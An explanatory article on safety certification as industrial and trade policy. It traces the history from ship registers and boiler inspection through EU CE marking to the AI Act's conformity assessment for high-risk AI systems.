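# AI safety certification as industrial and trade policy

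## What safety certification is and why governments tie it to trade

In safety certification, an independent body checks a product, or the organisation behind it, against published requirements and attests that it meets them. Ships have been certified since the eighteenth century and electrical goods since the end of the nineteenth. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 brought some artificial intelligence systems under the same kind of regime. Governments use certification to keep dangerous products off the market, and also to help domestic industries, open export markets and bargain with trading partners. These aims are hard to separate, because a rule that keeps out unsafe imports also protects domestic producers from competition. A certification scheme that tries to both protect the public and promote an industry may do one or both badly.

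### One product from design to shop

A standard is a published technical document on how a product should perform or how an organisation should work. Following one is voluntary unless a law makes it binding, in which case trade lawyers call it a "technical regulation". The term comes from Annex 1 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty in which members accept limits on their product rules. Gaps in a standard matter as much as its contents. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, and so cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe.

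Someone then has to show that the kettle meets the standard. Any procedure for doing so, from the maker's own checks to outside testing, is called conformity assessment. A laboratory might boil the kettle dry and measure how hot the handle gets, but someone must still review its report and sign a statement that the kettle meets the standard. The procedure is called self-declaration if the maker alone checks and signs (the AI Act's term is internal control), and certification if an independent body signs. Carnahan and Phelps describe self-declaration as usual where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad goods afterwards.

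The independent body may be incompetent, so most systems add accreditation, an official confirmation that a certifier or laboratory can do the work. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, calls accreditation "the last level of public control". Once a product is on sale, authorities, or certifiers acting for them, take samples from the market and test again, a practice called market surveillance. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires the private certifiers of radio transmitters to sample products of the kind they approve and report on the results every year.

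If the maker exports the kettle, mutual recognition matters a good deal. Under this arrangement, one jurisdiction accepts another's test results, certificates or rules. Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that accreditation allows WTO members to recognise each other's results, which spares companies a second round of costly tests. But Article 6.1 of the WTO agreement obliges members to accept foreign results only "whenever possible", and only once they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Accreditation helps to prove the foreign testing body's competence, but the importing government still decides whether to accept its results.

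A program that ranks job applicants goes through the same sequence as the kettle. The developer can seek a certificate for its own organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI work. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must either declare conformity itself or have the system assessed by a notified body, a certifier designated by a member state. Testing the program is harder than testing a kettle. Kuch and Kirmes (2024) found no objective measure of how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, no agreed threshold at which a model counts as robust, and no standard test for either. For complex models they fall back on indirect assessment, which means auditing the company's management system and monitoring the conditions of use. A certificate of that kind covers how the developer works and does not prove that the program ranks applicants fairly.

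Updates add to the difficulty, because a developer can change software every week, while a kettle stays the same after it leaves the factory. Article 5.2.7 of the WTO agreement limits the reassessment of a modified product to what is necessary to decide whether there is still adequate confidence that it meets the requirements. A retrained model could therefore need very little reassessment or an almost complete one.

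### What the buyer cannot see

Shoppers cannot tell whether a kettle's insulation will hold. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen to a market when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Suppose the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot observe x and must offer one price, p, for any car. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so no cars are sold. If buyers could have afforded every car, the average loss is half a unit of value per car.

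Akerlof called the car market a "finger exercise", and real markets rarely vanish, but a milder version of the problem matters for safety. Buyers cannot see how much a maker has spent on insulation, so careful makers cannot charge more for it and careless ones undercut them. The average product gets worse and some buyers give up. Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names, chains and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. Guarantees and brand names are weaker protection where safety is concerned, because a refund does little for a family whose kitchen has burned down and a rare fault may take years to damage a brand. Certification gives buyers information about a product's safety before they pay.

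A certificate helps only if buyers believe it. Akerlof made this point about schools, whose diplomas help their students only when employers trust the school. His paper also includes an early example of certification used to support trade. By 1967, some form of quality control under a 1963 Indian law covered about 85 per cent of India's exports, so the state was in effect vouching for its merchants to foreign buyers. Institutions that vouch for quality tend to be large and few, and Akerlof expected that "concentrations of power" could develop around them.

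### Insurers, boiler owners and the first certifiers

Commercial interests openly built the early schemes. In 1760 a group at a London coffee house founded the society that became Lloyd's Register, mainly to serve marine insurers. Until then, an insurer pricing a voyage had to inspect the ship in person or rely on hearsay. The Register's surveyors graded each ship's hull and equipment, and "A1" was the top grade for both. According to the University of Oxford business history case study *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*, underwriters held almost every seat on the committee, and subscribers faced a penalty for showing the register book to outsiders.

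In 1797 the society changed its rules so that a London-built ship could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while an identical ship from another British port dropped out after eight. More than 40 per cent of that year's new ships came from outside the capital. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*, a catalogue of the surviving records, confirms both the preference and the shipowners' anger. London yards may well have built better ships on average, but the rule graded ships by port when a surveyor could have graded their quality directly. Shipowners started a rival register in 1799. The two competed for a generation, both losing subscribers, and merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners.

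Boiler inspection came next, in response to explosions. Steam users in Manchester formed an association in 1854 that inspected members' boilers for a subscription. Explosions killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. The figures don't separate members' boilers from others, so they don't show whether inspection worked. The association at first paid nothing when a boiler exploded, and *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper, suggests that this gap may have prompted a company founded in 1859 to sell inspection and insurance together. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company did the same in the United States from 1866. According to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*, its founders reasoned that a policy would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would also guarantee that the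 inspection was good, since an insurer pays if it passes a bad boiler that later explodes.

Germany had both public and private boiler inspection. Prussia began requiring approval of steam boilers in 1831 and regular inspections by officials in 1856, while more liberal Baden had no inspections, according to the history site Meile der Innovationen. After a brewery boiler exploded in Mannheim in 1865, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded an inspection and insurance association there, the ancestor of the German family of inspection bodies known as TÜV. DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* reports that member companies could avoid government inspections from 1871. Boiler explosions continued to destroy factories after the change.

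American boiler makers also saw the value of a common rule. Their trade association adopted Hartford's specifications in 1889, a year after the insurer wrote them, according to a timeline from the National Board, a body of boiler inspectors. In 1905 an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people. ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, counts the disaster among the most important reasons for boiler laws. It began its own boiler code in 1911, on the proposal of Edward Meier, who was then its president and also ran a boiler company. The industry's interest in the code doesn't make it suspect, because a rule that helps good makers by holding their competitors to the same standard also protects the people who work near boilers.

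When electrical fires kept breaking out at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, the city's fire insurance authorities called in a young electrical inspector, William Merrill, who founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) the following year. According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the laboratory later drew its income from fees paid by the clients whose products it tested. This changed the incentives considerably, because a manufacturer who pays for a test wants to pass it, whereas an insurer wants the tester to be strict. Merrill saw no conflict, and in a 1913 remark that opens UL's *The Engineer and the World's Fair* (2019), he put manufacturers first among those the laboratory served, ahead of buyers, users and property owners.

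States often took over these private arrangements instead of replacing them. In 1864 Parliament made the testing of ships' cables compulsory, to specifications that Lloyd's Register had written. According to the University of Oxford study, many less scrupulous testing houses then opened to meet the new demand, and in 1871 the Board of Trade turned to the Register to do all the testing. The modern American system also relies on private certifiers, but under government supervision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, as Carnahan and Phelps describe, recognises and audits private laboratories that certify products for use at work, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products. The European Union's CE marking, which opened a single market among its member states, combines manufacturers' own declarations with certification by private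 bodies that public authorities designate.

### Four points of entry

Trade or industrial aims can shape certification at four points: what the standard says, who may certify, the conditions on who may qualify, and when the requirement takes effect. The WTO agreement has a rule for each, which suggests that its negotiators were aware of all four.

The content of a standard is the hardest part to police, because every requirement looks technical. Carnahan and Phelps contrast two standards for a water pipe. One sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the maker decide the rest. The other requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which excludes stainless steel pipe however strong it is. If the copper industry is domestic and the steel industry is foreign, the second standard works much like a tariff. The WTO agreement therefore calls for performance rules "wherever appropriate",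 requires governments to build on international standards where these exist, and forbids rules that restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate aim. Legitimate aims include health, the environment and national security, so a government can nearly always name one, and the argument is then about whether the rule is necessary to achieve it.

A government can also restrict imports without changing the standard, by controlling who may test products against it. If only domestic laboratories may certify, a foreign maker must ship samples abroad, wait in a queue and pay whatever the laboratory charges. The treaty requires equitable fees and equal treatment in the queue, but Article 6.4 only encourages governments to admit foreign certifiers. This is the weakest of the safeguards, and governments that use mandatory certification to keep imports out often exploit it.

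Conditions on who may qualify for certification, such as the London rule of 1797, depend on a product's origin or owner rather than on the product itself. The treaty sets a firm rule for these conditions. Foreign suppliers must have access to assessment on terms no less favourable than those given to domestic suppliers of like products.

The timing of a deadline can also favor home firms. An early deadline is hardest on the least prepared producers, who may well be the foreign ones that learned of the rule last, so the treaty requires a reasonable interval between publication and entry into force. A late deadline spares home firms the cost of compliance but leaves the public exposed in the meantime. Trade law does little to prevent such delay, because its purpose is to restrain regulation that hurts importers, and delay does not hurt them.

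The agreement does not cover services, and an AI screening tool that employers use over the internet may count as one. It also leaves governments' purchasing specifications to a separate treaty, so a ministry that buys such a tool can write its own conditions.

### The case for the link and the case against

Defenders of the link between safety and trade start from Akerlof's result that distrust shrinks markets. They argue that a trusted mark enlarges them, so a government that wants exports has a selfish reason to keep its mark strict. Lloyd's Register is the best historical example. Two rival ship registers had 163 and 75 subscribers in 1833, and the merged register had 721 in 1834, though a much lower price must account for some of that rise. By 1888 the Register classed 58 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, and many countries exempted ships it classed from government inspection.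 British shipping and safety at sea both gained. Replacing many tests with one also saves money, and the saving matters most to small exporters, who cannot spread the cost of repeated tests over large sales.

Another argument is financial, because certifiers have to train staff and build test methods before they earn anything. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by a group of academics, auditors and companies, argues that nobody makes that investment without a signal that customers will come, and that the signal for AI was weak. Safety advocates seldom have the budget to send that signal on their own, but a government that treats certification as industrial policy can send it by buying certified systems or requiring certificates.

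Critics of the link reply that a certification mark is useful only if outsiders trust it. Once buyers suspect that a certifier has favoured home firms, they discount all its certificates, including the honest ones, and again cannot tell good products from bad, as in Akerlof's used-car market. Roughly this happened after 1797, when the preference for London ships damaged the Register's standing as well as the provincial yards. The damage to safety is harder to spot than the damage to trade, because an excluded exporter complains at once and has a government to take up the complaint, while the people put at risk by a lenient certificate usually do not know it until something fails.

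How far the critics are right depends largely on whether outsiders can repeat the test. A foreign laboratory can boil a kettle dry, compare the result with the limit, and show that a requirement has no bearing on safety or that a certified product fails. Outsiders mostly can't repeat the hiring program's test, because there are no agreed measures and the result depends on the assessor's judgement. The Schwartz Reisman group wants governments to decide what AI certificates should aim at, because standards committees lack the legitimacy to do it. That is reasonable, but the government that sets those aims will often also be trying to build up an AI industry.

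## How CE marking built a single European market

By the late 1970s the members of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, charged no tariffs on each other's goods, but a kettle that was legal in France could still be illegal in Germany. Removing tariffs and quotas had exposed how many national product rules still restricted trade. The Community tried to replace these rules with common ones, and legislators wrote every technical detail into the law. According to the European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), they usually did so because they did not trust companies to be rigorous about health and safety. This "Old Approach" was slow because any government could veto a text until 1986, and new technology kept creating products that needed rules. CE marking, the letters "CE" on products such as kettles, came out of the search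 for a faster method.

### From a liqueur to a common mark

In September 1976 the German trading company Rewe asked to import Cassis de Dijon, a French liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. The German spirits authority replied that Rewe needed no import licence but could not sell the drink, because German rules required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol.

The rule applied to German and French producers alike, and the German government defended it as protection for the public. It argued that weak drinks build up a tolerance to alcohol more easily than strong ones, and that makers of weak liqueurs could unfairly undercut their competitors because tax made alcohol the most expensive ingredient. The Court of Justice (1979) rejected both arguments. Germans could already buy plenty of weak drinks and diluted many of the strong ones, and a label stating the alcohol content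 would protect buyers well enough. The court held that a member state could keep out a product lawfully sold in another only if its rule was necessary for a purpose such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax supervision. It found that the German minimum alcohol content mainly helped strong drinks by excluding weak ones from other member states.

Germany had also warned that the most lenient country's rule would spread to all the others, so that one member state could in effect legislate for the whole Community. This would matter little for liqueurs but a great deal for boilers. Under the Court's test, countries could keep rules that were necessary for health, but this left the market divided where safety was at stake. If France and Germany each had a defensible safety rule for kettles, each could often insist on its own, and a manufacturer would have to satisfy both.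 The judgment also gave officials no way to know whether the foreign goods they now had to accept were safe.

Governments took up this problem in the Council of the EU's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). Legislators would write only the "essential requirements" for products and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The standards would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the law. Governments also gave up the right to demand their own checks before sale, unless a directive for a particular sector provided for them, and relied on spot checks in the market instead. But they kept the power to withdraw a product they found dangerous, whatever documents came with it. The resolution ruled out lowering existing and justified levels of protection. It also described common rules and European standards as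 essential to making the Community's industry more competitive.

The new method allowed much broader laws, each covering a wide class of products or hazards. The European Commission counts some 27 directives based on elements of the New Approach, compared with about 700 traditional directives for industrial products. It credits the 27 with opening whole industrial sectors to free movement.

Shared requirements alone did not make governments trust each other's goods, because nobody had settled who would check the goods and how. Between 1989 and 1993 the Council drew up a common set of assessment procedures, called modules, for all the directives. Its decision of 22 July 1993 also set the rules for affixing the CE mark, and a companion directive, 93/68/EEC, added the single mark to product laws already in force. Toy and machinery manufacturers then used the same mark and chose from the same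 set of procedures.

The New Legislative Framework of 2008 corrected known weaknesses in the system. It gave accreditation and market surveillance a legal basis across the EU, made importers responsible for checking that foreign manufacturers had met their obligations, and supplied model clauses for future product laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which contains those clauses, acknowledges that the old criteria for notified bodies had not produced consistently high standards of work. The Commission regards the policy on market surveillance as the most important change because earlier laws had concentrated on getting goods onto the market.

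### How a kettle gets its mark

The law on electrical equipment states what a kettle must achieve, for example that it must not endanger people when used as intended. Legislators seldom specify a temperature for the handle or a thickness for the insulation, but they have to word the requirements precisely enough for a court to enforce them and for an assessor to apply them even if no standard exists.

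Those details come from private standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates. Experts draft the standard, with an annex that matches its clauses to those provisions, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. National standards bodies then vote on the draft. The standard has legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

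A manufacturer that follows the harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This shifts the burden of proof. A kettle maker that follows the standard can point to an insulation method that others have already judged adequate, instead of having to show that its own method is good enough. An authority can still overturn the presumption by showing that the maker applied the standard wrongly or that the standard itself is deficient. If the standard is deficient, the Commission can withdraw its citation, which ends the presumption.

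Companies may depart from a harmonised standard, but *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis (Gornet, 2025), concludes that these standards are often mandatory in practice. It also finds that large multinational companies are over-represented among those who write them. Letting industry supply the detail therefore gives most influence to the firms that can afford to send staff to committees. Most harmonised standards also cost money to read, although the Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in their disclosure.

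Governments accept this because they need the help. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, note that standards bodies have technical expertise that legislators lack and can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can revise a law. The Commission tries to keep control through its requests and its power over citation, and industry complains about both. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, blamed strict timelines, obstacles to citation and Europe-only changes to international standards for higher costs and new barriers to trade. The association has an interest in lighter control, but checking privately written rules before giving them legal force does cause the delay it describes.

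The maker then has to show that its kettle complies. Legislators choose from the menu of modules for each class of product according to its risk. The lightest module, which is enough for a kettle, is self-declaration backed by technical documents that the maker keeps for inspection. For riskier goods, a notified body may examine a specimen of the design, and another module then covers production. In the heaviest module, the notified body examines the design and assesses the maker's whole quality system. The menu includes quality systems because certifying every unit of a mass-produced article would often waste effort. A maker that departs from the harmonised standard may have to bring in a notified body, which is another reason to follow the standard. The AI Act borrows this structure for high-risk AI systems.

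A manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that a product meets all applicable EU requirements, and takes full responsibility for that claim. The mark does not mean that an authority has approved the product, that it was made in Europe, or that it is better made than competing products. The same two letters appear on a kettle that only its manufacturer has assessed and on a pacemaker that a notified body has examined. A four-digit number beside the letters shows that a notified body took part in checking production, but few shoppers are likely to know this.

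The mark therefore does little to solve Akerlof's problem of hidden quality. It mattered more to the officials who had to let foreign goods through. They could more easily accept a manufacturer's word because of a second law from 1985, the product liability directive, which made producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The injured person still had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but a manufacturer with assets in Europe put those assets at risk by signing a false declaration.

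### Whether common standards raised trade

The broadest measurement comes from *No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022), which covers trade in about 1,250 product categories among 26 countries from 1995 to 2014. Schmidt and Steingress looked for cases in which the importing country's standards body published a document that the exporting country's body had also published. These shared standards are a wider group than the harmonised standards of EU law, since they include many documents that no law refers to. They then compared the change in trade after a standard became shared with the change for products that had no newly shared standard, a method known as difference-in-differences. The comparison controls for whatever else affected a country's total exports or imports of a product in a given year, and for changes in overall trade between each pair of countries.

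On average, an event raised trade in the product by 0.59 per cent, about as much as cutting a tariff by 0.15 percentage points. For European Standards, which national bodies must adopt in place of any conflicting national standard, the increase was 0.73 per cent. These effects are small, but about 42 per cent of the trade flows saw at least one event in any given year. Together, the events added about 0.30 percentage points a year to trade growth, or 5 per cent of the total. Estimating the effect separately for each industry raises that contribution to 0.77 points, or 13 per cent. Tariff cuts over the same period added 0.06 points.

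Schmidt and Steingress checked whether standards bodies had chosen products whose trade was already growing, and found no significant difference in the four years before an event. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When they accounted for tariffs, using a smaller sample, the estimate fell to 0.36 per cent and was only weakly significant.

Over 62 per cent of the estimated gain came from trade between European countries. This fits the idea that common standards mainly enlarged Europe's home market, although part of the share must be due to the sample, in which 15 of the 26 countries were European. Standards classed under health, safety and environment contributed only 6 per cent. Standards filed under transport or engineering may also deal with safety, but the low figure is a reason not to credit the whole gain to safety rules.

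The gains also went to large firms. In French customs records from the same years, Schmidt and Steingress found that only the largest quarter of exporters sold significantly more after an event, by about 1.1 per cent, and they found no increase in the number of firms exporting. This is evidence against the claim that small exporters benefit most from common marks. The likely reason is that redesigning a product to meet a new standard is a fixed cost, which large firms bear more easily. The data do not show which firms adopted a standard, so this explanation rests on the economists' model.

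Evidence from the EU's enlargement bears more directly on the choice between common rules and the mutual recognition that followed from Cassis de Dijon. Hagemejer and Matuszczak (2024) used sector data from 1987 to 2020 in a gravity model, which predicts trade between two economies from their size and the costs of trading between them. Tariffs were already gone when the new members joined, so differences between sectors are more likely to reflect product rules. Trade grew more in sectors under the Old or the New Approach than in those that relied on mutual recognition, and the difference was clearest in the new members' exports to the older ones. This suggests that the 1985 reformers were right to think mutual recognition would not be enough.

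Europe's integration in goods is only partly due to product rules. The single market also abolished customs formalities and VAT checks at internal borders, as the European Central Bank (2025) notes. The bank finds goods trade well integrated and services much less so, and names chemicals and electronics among the industries that benefit from harmonised standards.

Countries outside the arrangement had mixed results. In theory, replacing many national standards with one European standard helps foreign exporters too. Schmidt and Steingress cite Reyes (2011), who found that harmonising EU electronics standards led more American firms to export to the EU. But *Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) found that regional agreements on standards raised trade among the participants and could reduce the exports of countries left out, especially where the common standard was stricter than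 before. An earlier version (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) reported that excluded rich countries gained while excluded developing countries lost. Mattoo has explained that the level of a standard matters so much because an exporter who cannot meet it sells nothing, however many national rules the standard replaced.

*Help or hindrance*, a study of African textile and clothing exports, found that European standards that differed from international ones reduced those exports, while standards aligned with those of ISO, the international standards body, restricted them less. Ordinary clothing does not carry the CE mark, so the result concerns European standards in general. It still suggests that a common market can raise the cost of entry for exporters from poorer countries outside it, even if no one intends to exclude them.

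### Checks after sale

Since most kettles go on sale with only the manufacturer's declaration that they meet the rules, public protection depends heavily on market surveillance. National inspectors who find a dangerous kettle can ban it in their own country, and must then inform the Commission. If the ban is found to be justified, the other member states must also keep the kettle off their markets. A rapid alert system passes on warnings about dangerous consumer goods.

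Failure rates from such checks are easy to misread. Inspectors with money for fifty tests will sensibly buy the fifty chargers that look worst, so a high failure rate may reflect good targeting more than the quality of the average charger on sale. Non-compliance can also mean anything from a missing address to a handle that can electrocute someone. A rise in the rate may mean that goods have become worse, or only that inspectors have become better at picking out the bad ones.

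The history of the rules is a more reliable sign that enforcement was weak. In 2008 the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to monitor how well the CE mark worked and to plan against its abuse. They also called on member states to give their authorities enough powers and money. In 2019 they replaced the market surveillance rules with Regulation 2019/1020, which covers 70 EU product laws. Most of its surveillance provisions have applied since July 2021. The regulation aims to strengthen cooperation between product inspectors and customs officers and to help authorities deal with online sales.

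Online marketplaces are a particular problem because the 2008 framework relied on importers. An importer has to put its name and address on the product, check that the manufacturer carried out the assessment, and pay damages if the product is defective. When a shopper orders a kettle directly from a seller outside the EU, there may be no importer. Ten thousand kettles that would have arrived in one container, with one importer responsible for them, instead arrive as ten thousand parcels addressed to private homes. EU product law still applies if the website targets EU customers and ships to them, but a national inspector can do little about a seller on another continent who has signed a false declaration or none at all.

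The 2019 regulation closes part of this gap by requiring many kinds of product to have a responsible business inside the EU, which can be the warehouse company that packs and posts the goods. Authorities now have someone to contact, but the regulation does not provide the staff to open parcels.

### A larger home market with national policing

As industrial policy, CE marking worked mainly by removing barriers between European countries. A firm that could sell one design from Portugal to Denmark had an advantage over a firm confined to one country, so the policy did not need to favour European manufacturers over foreign ones. Foreign makers could use the same standards, modules and mark. CE marking therefore avoided the most obvious conflict between industrial policy and safety, in which a government bends a requirement to suit a domestic producer.

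Several features of CE marking made a single market possible. Governments had to agree only on essential requirements, which left much less to negotiate than a full technical specification. National standards bodies had to withdraw conflicting standards, so the old barriers could not survive alongside the new rules. The presumption of conformity stopped unconvinced authorities from routinely demanding further proof. The power to withdraw dangerous goods made it politically safe for governments to give up border checks.

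Some of the features that opened the market also weakened enforcement. A product that enters through one member state can circulate in all of them, but each country pays for its own inspectors. An authority that tests chargers protects consumers across the EU but recovers none of the cost from its neighbours, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Because routine checks before sale are banned, a false declaration may go unnoticed until thousands of people have bought the product. These risks were easier to accept in 1985, when most goods reached buyers through shops and importers that a national court could hold to account.

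## How an AI system obtains the CE mark

The AI Act extends CE marking to software. A provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, must determine whether the system is high-risk. If it is, the provider must build it to a set of requirements, have it assessed, sign a declaration and affix the mark. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, changed parts of this process in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the Act. The rules bind any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. After a postponement, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

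### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight headings, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts CVs by language might qualify, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly can't, because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but still requires providers to register.

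A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party assessment of the product. Diagnostic software that is itself a medical device can meet both conditions. Since the amendment, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A product also does not qualify merely because an outside body has to check its radio for interference.

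The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. They apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only once legislators or the Commission have written them into the laws for those products. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a maker of factory robots will follow one set of rules instead of two. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

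### What the system has to achieve

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the requirements. The provider of a hiring tool must first list the harms it can foresee, such as the tool rejecting qualified women more often than equally qualified men. It must then reduce them through design, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat these steps for as long as the tool is in use. Before sale, it must test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, which must suit the tool's purpose.

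Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting in which employers will use the tool. The law presumes that a provider meets this last requirement if it trains and tests the tool on data that reflect that place and setting. A foreign supplier whose data come from American applicants may have to collect European data, which its European competitors probably already hold. The requirement has a sound safety reason, since a model trained on American careers may misjudge a German apprenticeship, but it costs the foreign firm more. A provider may also need applicants' ethnicity to check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Article 4a, which the amendment inserted, lets it process such sensitive data under strict safeguards if no other data would do.

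The provider must prepare technical documentation, make the tool log its operation, and tell employers how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The hiring tool must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Products that satisfy the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement.

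None of these articles sets a numerical threshold for accuracy, robustness or bias. For a product such as a kettle, a harmonised standard would supply those figures. The harmonised standards for AI are late, and a provider that has to sign its declaration of conformity before they arrive must choose and justify an acceptable error rate itself. If the standards bodies don't produce the standards, the Commission can write substitute rules, called common specifications.

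Finally, the provider needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures covering design, testing, data, incident reports and staff responsibilities. This is the most disputed item in the cost estimates.

### Who does the checking

Article 43 requires self-declaration for seven of the eight headings in Annex III, including employment, even where no harmonised standard exists. A hiring tool can therefore carry the CE mark when only its provider has examined it. The Commission may later require assessment by notified bodies for these uses, but it must first consider how well self-declaration has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

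Biometric systems, the eighth heading, include those that recognise faces at a distance or infer emotions. They get closer scrutiny. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between self-declaration and a notified body, which assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Without those standards or common specifications, a provider must use a notified body.

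AI in Section A products goes through the assessment that the product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, but they must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
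|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider alone |
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in a Section A product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
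| AI in a Section B product, such as a car or a machine | Whoever the product law requires; the AI Act's own procedures do not apply |

Public authorities take over in a few cases. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, is responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. It has to delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

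National authorities can also let a system onto their own market before its assessment is complete. Article 46 allows this for exceptional reasons, including "the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets". A government could be tempted to use this exception to protect its own industry, but the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, the permission is temporary, and other member states have 15 days to object.

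### Who may be a notified body

A notified body must be a legal entity established under the law of a member state. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and it may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It also needs permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. A national authority designates the body. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the body holds an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

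The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. The codes refer to product laws, kinds of biometric system or technologies. For example, a body designated for image and video systems needs a further code before it can assess generative AI. To reduce the risk of having too few assessors, the amendment also lets bodies already notified under a Section A product law assess the AI in those products, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028.

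Certifiers outside the EU can take part only if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the same requirements as EU certifiers or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Without an agreement, a laboratory in California cannot issue a valid certificate, however good it is, and a Californian maker of face-recognition software must hire a body inside the EU. A Californian maker of a hiring tool does not need one because it assesses its own product. Self-declaration is easier for foreign suppliers, but it gives the public less protection.

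### Declaration, mark and monitoring

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it with the technical file for ten years. The CE mark on software can be digital, as long as users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. The provider then registers itself and its Annex III system in the EU database. The entries for police, migration and border systems are not public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

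A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the declaration and the technical file exist, keeps copies of both, and answers to the authorities. It must resign and inform the authorities if it believes the provider is breaking the rules.

After sale, the provider has to collect information on how the system performs, correct faults and report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider might have to report that its tool illegally discriminates against older applicants, even if nobody is physically hurt. Employers must also monitor the tool, assign competent staff to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is being used on them. Much of the protection depends on this stage because no outsider is required to check the tool before sale.

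### Why frontier models have no CE mark

General-purpose AI models, including the most capable ones (frontier models), carry no CE mark, but their developers have duties under the Act. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A code of practice helps developers comply, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

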